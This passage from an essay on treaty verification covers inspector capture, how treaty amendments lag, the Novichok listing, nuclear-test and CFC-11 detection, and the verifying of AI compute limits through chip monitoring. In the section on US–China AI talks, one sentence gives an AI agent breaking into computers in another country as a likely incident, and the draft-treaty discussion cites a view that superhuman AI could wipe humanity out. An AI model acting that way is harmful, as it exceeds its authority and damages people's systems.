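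They also cite a 2013 study of offshore oil platforms by Lucija Muehlenbachs, Stefan Staubli and Mark Cohen as evidence that continuing relationships between inspectors and companies lead to milder penalties. This weakness differs from the one in Florida because an inspector may see a violation clearly and still go easy on a manager he knows.

The results on experience complicate the case for rotation. In one of their checks, limited to teams whose members were all about 30 or younger, the number of reported violations varied with the longest-serving member's years at the company (t) roughly in proportion to

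e^(0.06t − 0.003t²)

At five years this comes to 1.25, so a team with a five-year veteran would report about 25% more violations than a team of newcomers, and replacing the veteran with a newcomer would lose about a fifth of the findings. That loss is at least as large as the gain from a fresh inspector in Florida. The comparison is rough because restaurants differ from factories and the coefficients are rounded, but it suggests that rotation helps only if the replacement is about as experienced as the person leaving.

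An inspectorate can manage this by moving experienced people between sites. The OPCW's seven-year limit, by contrast, removes them from the organisation altogether.

### Living beside the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts far more familiarity than most inspectorates. It began placing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each site normally has at least two, with offices there. On most working days they walk through the plant, watch maintenance and talk to the operators.

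The arrangement has some of the protections that the researchers introduced in Gujarat. The plants pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but they don't choose their inspectors or set their salaries. The NRC also limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one site. It has revised the limit over time and now allows up to seven years. A longer stay keeps an inspector who knows the plant's pipes and repair history, and spares families a move, but it also gives friendships with plant staff more time to form. An inspector who reaches the limit can move to another plant, where he can use his general knowledge but not his knowledge of the old plant.

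There is little evidence on how much detection suffers when a new inspector takes over. The NRC keeps statistics on its resident inspectors' experience, but these don't measure what newcomers miss. Inspectors can also miss problems at a plant where they work every day. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had been developing for years while NRC inspectors worked at the site.

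The affair reflected worse on the NRC's headquarters than on its resident inspectors. Headquarters had wanted plants of this type inspected for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that headquarters did this largely to save the owner money, which the NRC's chairman disputed. If the inspector general was right, rotating the inspectors at the plant would not have prevented the leniency, because it came from people who did not work there.

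### The regulators before Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a sharper conflict than the IAEA's dual role. The commission found that regulators and TEPCO had known for years that a large tsunami could knock out the plant's power. In the early 1990s, when officials were considering whether plants should prepare for a long blackout, they asked the power companies to help write the reasons for not requiring it. This comes close to the evidence of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for, because officials decided against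 a specific safety measure and the industry helped write the justification.

Frequent rotation did not protect Japan's nuclear regulators from capture. Japanese ministries usually move officials to a new post every few years, and the commission criticised the regulators' lack of expertise. A new official who does not understand a reactor has to ask the company that runs it, so he may be more dependent on that company than an inspector with seven years at an American plant.

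The commission's broader explanation is less convincing. In the English edition, Kurokawa blamed Japanese culture, including deference to authority, and critics objected that this excused the people who made the decisions. The finding of collusion also doesn't prove that an independent regulator would have prevented the accident. The regulator would still have had to order better protection against a tsunami that many experts considered unlikely, and TEPCO would have had to build it in time.

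In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a new authority outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and restricted the authority's staff from moving back to ministries with that role. The change took 18 months, even after a disaster as undeniable as Fukushima.

### What a treaty can borrow

The IAEA and the OPCW employ their own inspectors and pay them from common budgets, which avoids the worst feature of the old Gujarat system, where the inspected party hired its own auditor. But a state can often reject individual inspectors, which gives it some influence over who inspects it.

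Suppose an organisation has 20 inspectors, five of them strict, and picks a team of three at random. The chance of at least one strict member is 60%. If the inspected state can identify the strict inspectors and reject two of them, the chance falls to 44%. If it can reject all five, the chance is zero. In 2023, Iran withdrew permission for experienced IAEA inspectors, which shows that a government can reject inspectors on a large scale.

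A treaty could limit how many inspectors a state can reject, or require it to give reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits when a state can reject them. A state can strike names off the list of inspectors in advance, but once it has been notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone on the team.

Back-checks are harder to copy if they need a second visit, because every extra visit reopens the argument about secrets. But some back-checks don't need a second visit. An inspectorate can divide a sample between two laboratories, or ask a second group of analysts to judge the same photographs without seeing the first group's conclusions. Governments can also compare reports with their own satellite data.

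Paying arms inspectors for accuracy would be difficult, since they rarely learn the true answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution from the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A cooperative government could do this for a treaty by hiding a dummy weapon part at one of its own sites and telling only the head of the inspectorate. The results would measure how often inspectors find and report a violation, which in most treaties is a guess. They would be less informative about inspections in a hostile country, where the host is trying to mislead the inspectors.

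The evidence on familiarity probably carries over best to missile inspectors, because it concerns how people pay attention and get along. It supports rotating experienced inspectors between countries and giving them good checklists. It gives little reason to think rotation would stop deliberate pressure, which was strong in Gujarat despite the three-year rule.

These studies cover little about sponsoring governments, which exerted most of the proven pressure on UN and chemical weapons inspectors. The pollution board in Gujarat had no obvious use for auditors' reports beyond regulating plants, whereas the United States had other uses for what it learned through UNSCOM. Random assignment and back-checks would have caught a false report about a factory, but the reports were not the problem at UNSCOM.

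The largest difference may be that a state can leave a treaty. An inspectorate that fears losing a country has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody has bribed or threatened its staff. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the study similarly submitted no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest seem to have been especially likely to skip it under the old system. Stricter auditing did not lead more plants to skip the audit. In the second year, 70% of plants under the new system submitted one, against 64% under the old system, a difference that could be chance. But the law allowed the board to close a plant that failed to submit and to cut off its water and electricity, and a treaty organisation has no such power over a state.

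## How treaties and monitoring networks have been kept up to date

Gujarat's pollution board could approve new audit rules and apply them to every plant, but treaty members have to agree on changes among themselves. The treaty's amendment clause determines how many members must agree and whether a change binds those that object. The objectors may include states that benefit from the gap the change would close.

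### Who can block a change

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a slow procedure for amending the main text and a faster one for changing the technical annexes. To amend the main text, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against it. Once every government that voted yes has ratified the amendment, it binds all members, including those that abstained.

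The OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change to the annexes, and its Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes. If a member objects, it goes to the full conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority if members cannot reach consensus. The change takes effect for all members 180 days after the director-general announces the approval.

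This faster procedure covers only administrative and technical matters, such as adding a nerve agent to the list of controlled chemicals. It explicitly excludes the rules on challenge inspections, so members cannot use it to make those inspections easier to request.

Other treaties strike the balance differently:

| Type of update | Example | Who can block it | Does it bind objectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
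| Full amendment | Main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member that votes no | It cannot pass over a no vote, but it binds abstainers |
| Simplified annex change | List of controlled chemicals | More than a third of those voting | Yes |
| Majority adjustment | Faster cuts under the Montreal Protocol | More than a third of those voting, or half of either the developing or the developed countries voting | Yes |
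| Tacit acceptance | Ship safety rules | More than a third of members, or members with half of the world's merchant tonnage | No |
| Reinterpretation by a board | IAEA decisions of 1992 | Half of the board members voting | Yes, according to the IAEA, but a state may refuse to cooperate |
| Review conference | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any member, because decisions need consensus | Its conclusions are political commitments |
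| Expiry with renewal | New START | Either party | Nobody is bound after expiry |

Tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object, comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two thirds of the members to accept an amendment before it took effect, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules. Objectors can stay outside a new rule, but their ships still have to call at ports in countries that apply it. Missile bases don't depend on access to other countries, so an arms treaty that let objectors opt out could lose the states it most needed to check.

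The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, goes furthest in binding members that object to a change. Its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already controls, and the decision also binds those that voted against it. Controlling a new group of chemicals requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under a similar clause in a draft convention in the Cyber Policy Portal's database, an amendment takes effect for each state 90 days after that state ratifies it.

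Review conferences are the weakest way to keep a treaty up to date. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years and try to agree on a final document, but in 2022 Russia alone blocked it.

### The Novichok listing

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW had confirmed the chemical's identity by 12 April. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed a woman.

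Novichoks were not on Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. On 16 October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Council recommended the addition on 14 January 2019, but one member objected within the 90 days allowed. The decision does not name the member, though TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia initially opposed the proposal.

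Russia had made its own proposal on 29 November 2018, which also met an objection. The four governments then held consultations, and Russia submitted a modified version on 24 September 2019, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November. (The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* gives 28 November, but both decisions are dated 27 November.) The director-general notified members on 10 December, so the changes were set to enter into force on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex* (2019).

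| Stage | End of stage | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the attack to the first proposal | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| From the proposal to the Council's recommendation | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| From the recommendation to adoption | 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| From adoption to formal notice | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| From notice to entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 |
| Total | | 826 |

The update lag was therefore 826 days, or about two years and three months. The objection lengthened the third stage from 90 days to 317, adding about seven and a half months. The delay before the formal procedure began was almost as long, because governments waited 187 days after the OPCW's confirmation to propose a change.

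The delay produced a longer list. Russia's proposal added a group of nerve agents called carbamates, which the Western proposal had left out. The OPCW's director-general noted that both proposals passed by consensus. The Western governments could have tried to outvote Russia, as a majority had done in 2018 on identifying those responsible for attacks in Syria. That possibility may have encouraged Russia to settle, although nothing in the decisions proves it.

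These were the first chemicals that members had added since the convention took effect in 1997, Chemistry World reported. But the Soviet Union had developed Novichoks during the Cold War. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. Measured from the book, the lag is about 12 years. Governments had some reason to keep quiet, because listing a poison also draws attention to its formula.

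The 2018 poisoning was already illegal because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Listing Novichoks brought them under the rules on declarations and inspections, so a state that makes even small permitted quantities now has to report them. The listing does not help inspectors find a laboratory that a state has chosen to hide.

### How long repairs take

| Repair | Gap became clear | Repair took effect | Lag |
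|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA request for earlier design information | June 1991 | February 1992 | 8 months (12 years for Iran) |
| Novichok listing | March 2018 | June 2020 | 2 years 3 months |
| IMO ship and port security code | September 2001 | July 2004 | 2 years 10 months |
| IAEA swipe sampling under existing rights | June 1991 | June 1995 | 4 years |
| Additional Protocol, model text | June 1991 | May 1997 | 6 years, and longer for each state to accept it |
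| Limits on missile warheads (START I) | 1970 | 1994 | 24 years |

The starting dates involve some judgement. For example, the September 11 attackers used aircraft, but the attacks made governments look for similar weaknesses in shipping. IMO members adopted the security code in December 2002, and it took effect by tacit acceptance on 1 July 2004. It applied to almost all of the world's merchant fleet from that day, whereas states have joined the Additional Protocol one at a time since 1997.

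The table also makes repairs look faster than they are, because it leaves out those that never happened. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, has no inspectorate. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, doubt that legal form does much to explain whether regimes adapt. They argue that the nuclear, biological and chemical regimes have been able to adapt when their members were united and have struggled when the great powers were divided. The warhead case supports them, since no amendment clause would have produced a limit on multiple warheads in 1972, when the United States did not want one. But legal form matters once most governments want a change. A few reluctant states could delay the Novichok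 listing only until the next conference, while a state that dislikes the Additional Protocol can stay outside it indefinitely.

### Treaties that end on purpose

Negotiators can also force an update by giving a treaty an end date. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that this can make a promise more credible. Governments often cannot predict who will gain most from an agreement, and a member that does badly under a permanent one may break it. If the agreement lasts only five years, that member can put up with the bad terms until they expire, then renegotiate using what everyone has learned.

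Her main example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota to keep prices stable. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas would expire. Governments changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last.

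In *The Continent of International Law* (2020), Koremenos also reports on a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. Most had an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. End dates were more common where the future was harder to predict. Two earlier papers add qualifications. According to *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, states use end dates less when such dates are burdensome. The model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* also includes "noise", variation in results that has nothing to do with the agreement. Noise makes renegotiation less useful because governments learn less from experience. For example, if inspectors find no violations in a year, the state may have complied or it may have hidden its weapons well.

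The case for an end date can be put in a simple formula, which is an illustration and not Koremenos's own model. Let V be the value of keeping a treaty for another term, and u the extra value of bringing its rules up to date. A permanent treaty collapses with probability p, and a treaty with an end date fails to win renewal with probability q. Renegotiation costs c. The end date is worthwhile if

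(1 − q)(V + u) − c > (1 − p)V

Suppose V is 100, p is 10%, q is 20% and c is 5. If the old rules still work well (u = 0), the left side is 75 and the right side is 90, so the permanent treaty is better. If updating the rules is worth 30 (u = 30), the left side rises to 99 and the treaty with an end date is better, even though the end date doubles the risk of losing the treaty. An end date therefore suits agreements whose methods go out of date quickly, if the parties are likely to renew the agreement.

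However, an end date gives governments an easy way out. A government usually has to give notice and explain itself to leave a permanent arms treaty, but it can let an expiring one lapse, which is how New START ended in February 2026. Koremenos points out that an agreement may end because it has solved its problem, as she says the coffee agreements did. Coffee growers had reason to disagree, because prices fell sharply after governments suspended the quotas in 1989.

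Her sample shows that governments choose end dates when the future is uncertain, but not that arms treaties with end dates survive longer or detect more violations. Having no end date does not protect a treaty much either, since the United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties, which had none.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best example of an end date helping verification. It originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. That decision gave IAEA staff their 1995 deadline for proposing better safeguards. The members then extended the treaty indefinitely, which kept it from expiring but removed that kind of deadline.

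### Detecting nuclear tests

The failure of the 1963 talks on a complete test ban gave governments a reason to improve seismology, the study of waves that travel through the ground. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Comparing the two types of wave helps seismologists tell a test from an earthquake, but they need a clear signal.

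Daley points out that the rival demands for three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept. Better instruments have since reduced the uncertainty, but governments still have to decide how much to accept for smaller explosions.

In 1958 Western and Soviet scientists thought that a network of about 180 stations could identify most underground explosions equivalent to 5,000 tonnes of TNT or more. The network built for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can now identify explosions of about 500 tonnes. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

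When complete, this International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities:

- 170 seismic stations
- 60 infrasound stations, which pick up very low sounds in the air
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for explosions in the ocean
- 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles, and in some cases gases
- 16 laboratories, which analyse the samples.

The network's detection methods complement one another because seismic waves can indicate an explosion but not whether it was nuclear, which radioactive gas can show if enough of it leaks out. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, reports that 307 of the facilities had been certified by February 2026.

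A country can make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A one-kiloton test could then look like a test of 25 to 50 tonnes, far below the network's general threshold. According to the study, tests of 100 tonnes to one kiloton could help a country pursue better weapon designs. But a country planning such a test could not be sure how well the cavity would muffle it.

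### The dispute over Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its tests. China denied the charge and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

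The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He saw very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion. The CTBTO then said that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that this data alone could not establish their cause. The coordinates it published for them are about 60 km apart, though locations for such weak signals may be inaccurate.

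A rule that seismologists derived from Soviet tests in hard rock helps to put the magnitude in context:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. If decoupling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, the real explosion would have been roughly 110 to 220 tonnes. (The rule is less reliable for such small explosions.) The American claim is therefore physically possible, but an ordinary earthquake can have the same magnitude.

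Independent experts could not determine whether a nuclear test had taken place. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR for *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the ratio of the waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could neither confirm nor deny a test. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that it searched several databases and found no seismic event at the site that day. This is weak evidence against the claim, because databases often omit events this small.

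Comparing new signals with recordings of past explosions might reveal blasts of a few tonnes at known test sites, according to a 2020 report cited by Liang. In the autumn of 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to spot decoupled tests, according to Trevithick (2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such disputes, but only once it is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States and China. Kommersant reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia in November 2026. Some played the inspectors and others the inspected state, with planted evidence but no nuclear material. The network has become far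 more sensitive since 1963, but until the treaty is in force, inspectors have no right to go to Lop Nur to follow up its weakest signals.

### Tracing the CFC-11

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to phase out its production by 2010, with minor exceptions. Governments report their own production, so a country that overlooks an illegal factory will report nothing unusual. The treaty depended heavily on these reports, as the IAEA depended on states' declarations before 1991.

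Atmospheric scientists provided an independent check in May 2018, when they reported that CFC-11 in the air had been falling more slowly since 2012 than it should have. Their data suggested that some of the new emissions came from eastern Asia but were not enough to identify the country, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in China had admitted using the gas.

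*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, published by Rigby, Park and colleagues in May 2019, traced much of the source to eastern China. Monitoring stations outside Asia recorded the expected decline, but Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan picked up growing spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air reached them. The researchers used weather data to simulate how the gas had travelled to the stations, and adjusted the emissions in their models until the results matched the measurements.

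The simulations pointed mainly to Shandong, Hebei and nearby Chinese provinces. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, an excess of about 28,000 tonnes over the four years.

China's environment ministry questioned the research and called for more thorough work, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). But the authorities also inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the increase. The drop probably resulted from action by government and industry, which the public reports may have prompted. However, foam made with CFC-11 leaks the gas for decades, and eastern China may have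 had up to 112,000 tonnes more of it stored in foam and other products in 2019 than before 2013.

The treaty's members did not need to change its rules to get this result, since the production was already illegal. Detecting the production was the slow part. Emissions started to rise in about 2013, but nobody reported the problem for five years, and scientists took another year to trace it to particular provinces.

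The delay was partly due to where the stations were. Scientists had put the early ones far from industry to measure the background atmosphere, where pollution from different countries has already mixed. Such stations can show that global emissions have risen but are poor at showing where. Gosan and Hateruma were close enough to eastern China to do both.

Scientists used these two stations to trace 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, but they could not tell where the rest came from. In *Banned CFC emissions tracked to eastern China* (Morton, 2019), Rigby says that existing networks did not monitor India, South America or Africa at all. In 2021 the treaty's members agreed to look for ways to improve regional monitoring. Until new stations are working, a factory in one of those regions could release the same amount of CFC-11 with much less risk of being traced.

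## How quickly verification methods for AI agreements could become outdated

A molecule of CFC-11 made today is identical to one made in 1987, so a monitoring station in the right place can stay useful for decades. But AI training changes from year to year, and a rule that covers every dangerous model when governments sign it could miss some dangerous models a few years later. No government yet inspects another's AI development under a treaty, so the evidence has to come from proposals, technical trends and the tests that researchers already run on AI models.

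### Where the US–China talks stand

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

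The incident channel would be useful, but each government would learn only what the other chose to report, so it is not verification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

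On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

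Neither side appears to have reported a separate November session of the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Why inspectors would count chips

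Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP.

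The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably wipe us out, so they set the limits low. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the upper limit.

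Inspectors can't easily count calculations after the fact, and software and data are easy to copy and hide. Chips are a better target. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The draft's coalition would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and challenge inspections, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what they do. Nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

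An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations per second. Suppose it manages 40% of that in practice:

16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

Sixteen chips would then need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, so the cap on unmonitored chips protects the upper limit well but the lower one poorly.

### How a compute limit goes out of date

The upper limit is useful only while a dangerous model needs more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Let g be the factor by which it falls each year. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need 10^24 / g^t after t years, and it will slip below 10^22, where the draft requires no monitoring, after

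t = ln(100) / ln(g)

The last column of this table applies the same method to 10^21 FLOP, which is about what one H100 can do in a month.

| g | Years until the capability needs less than 10^22 FLOP | Years until one chip can do the training in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Researchers disagree widely about g. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, close to the value in the first row. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the slip could take from under three years to almost eight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a common scale and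 estimated g at about six.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the two highest rates. It is a quick analysis, and its estimates range from 16× to 60× per year depending on the method. Scher measured how much less compute later developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. This is probably the right measure for a treaty, since a cheating state would often be copying something known to be possible. But later developers can also reduce the compute they need by training on the output of stronger models, and this reduction would be smaller if a treaty stopped companies from building stronger models.

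*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), however, found that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. So g may fall as runs shrink towards 10^22 FLOP. I would not treat any single row as a forecast, but a negotiator who planned for g = 3 and got g = 16 would lose two and a half years.

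Training compute also doesn't account for improvements developers make to a model after training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, found that most of the improvements they surveyed, such as giving a model tools, helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with well over that amount.

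### Changing the limits or slowing the research

The draft has two remedies. The coalition could change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and it would restrict research that makes AI more capable or undermines verification.

To keep a capability out of reach, the coalition would have to divide the upper limit by g every year. At g = 3, the limit would fall in five years from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21, which 16 chips could reach in about a week. Inspectors would then have to watch small companies and university departments, and a few years later almost anyone with a good chip. Lowering the limit also would not affect models that developers have already trained.

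Each change also needs approval. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say, so that the agreement can respond quickly, and would start with an Executive Council of the United States and China. This avoids having to seek consensus among many members, but if both countries must agree, either could block a change that hurt it. The European Union's task is easier because its members share an authority that can make such changes, which the United States and China lack. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risks, and the European Commission can change that threshold unless the EU's parliament or member governments object, normally within three months.

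The time past repairs took suggests how outdated a compute threshold could become while governments negotiate. The last three columns show the factor by which the compute needed for the same capability would fall by the time each repair took effect.

| Past repair | Lag | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA request for early design information | 8 months | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Novichok listing | 2 years 3 months | 12 | 56 | 510 |
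| IAEA swipe sampling | 4 years | 81 | 1,300 | 66,000 |
| Additional Protocol, model text | 6 years | 730 | 47,000 | 17 million |

The largest figures are unrealistic, since no trend is likely to continue that fast for six years. The draft's two limits are a factor of 100 apart. A repair that took as long as the Novichok listing would come in time at g = 3 or 6 but not at 16, and one that took as long as the Additional Protocol would come too late at every rate in the table.

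*Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies earlier security agreements and concludes that an AI agreement would need a way to adapt to rapid technological change. One case is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. Its members normally revise their control lists every year, which is fast by treaty standards. But they decide by consensus, so a single member, such as Russia, can block an update even when the lists are reviewed on schedule. In 2024 the United States, Britain and others introduced similar controls on quantum computers outside the arrangement.

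Restricting research would address the cause by lowering g. If it cut g from 3 to 1.5, a capability would take 11.4 years instead of 4.2 to fall from one limit to the other. However, research leaves much less to inspect than a data centre does. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, and a small team could make an important discovery without telling anyone. People could also keep using existing AI models, which might speed up the research.

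An authority that decides which computer science is too dangerous to pursue would have a great deal of power, and governments could use it to suppress research they disliked for other reasons. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up useful AI and creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think racing to build superintelligence is worse. Readers who think the danger is much lower will find the research restrictions hard to justify, even if they accept the limits on chips.

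Not all critics of compute thresholds oppose regulation. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The erosion described above supports this more modest use. A threshold that is out of date by a factor of ten still identifies the largest projects, but it no longer shows that everything below it is safe.

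### Six layers of verification

Even with a good threshold, someone has to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of monitoring, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Together, this monitoring would have to confirm that declared training happened as claimed, that the models passed any required tests, that known data centres were used for nothing else, and that nobody had a hidden data centre.

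| Layer | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Neither side may trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Nobody can yet reliably verify a whole cluster's work this way |
| Sensors | Measure power use and other physical signs of activity | Needs better models of what honest work looks like, and tamper-proof enclosures |
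| Whistleblowers | Let staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three layers need the most research. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around these layers until that research makes substantial progress, while the three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance fairly soon. The researchers found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or test many of these solutions.

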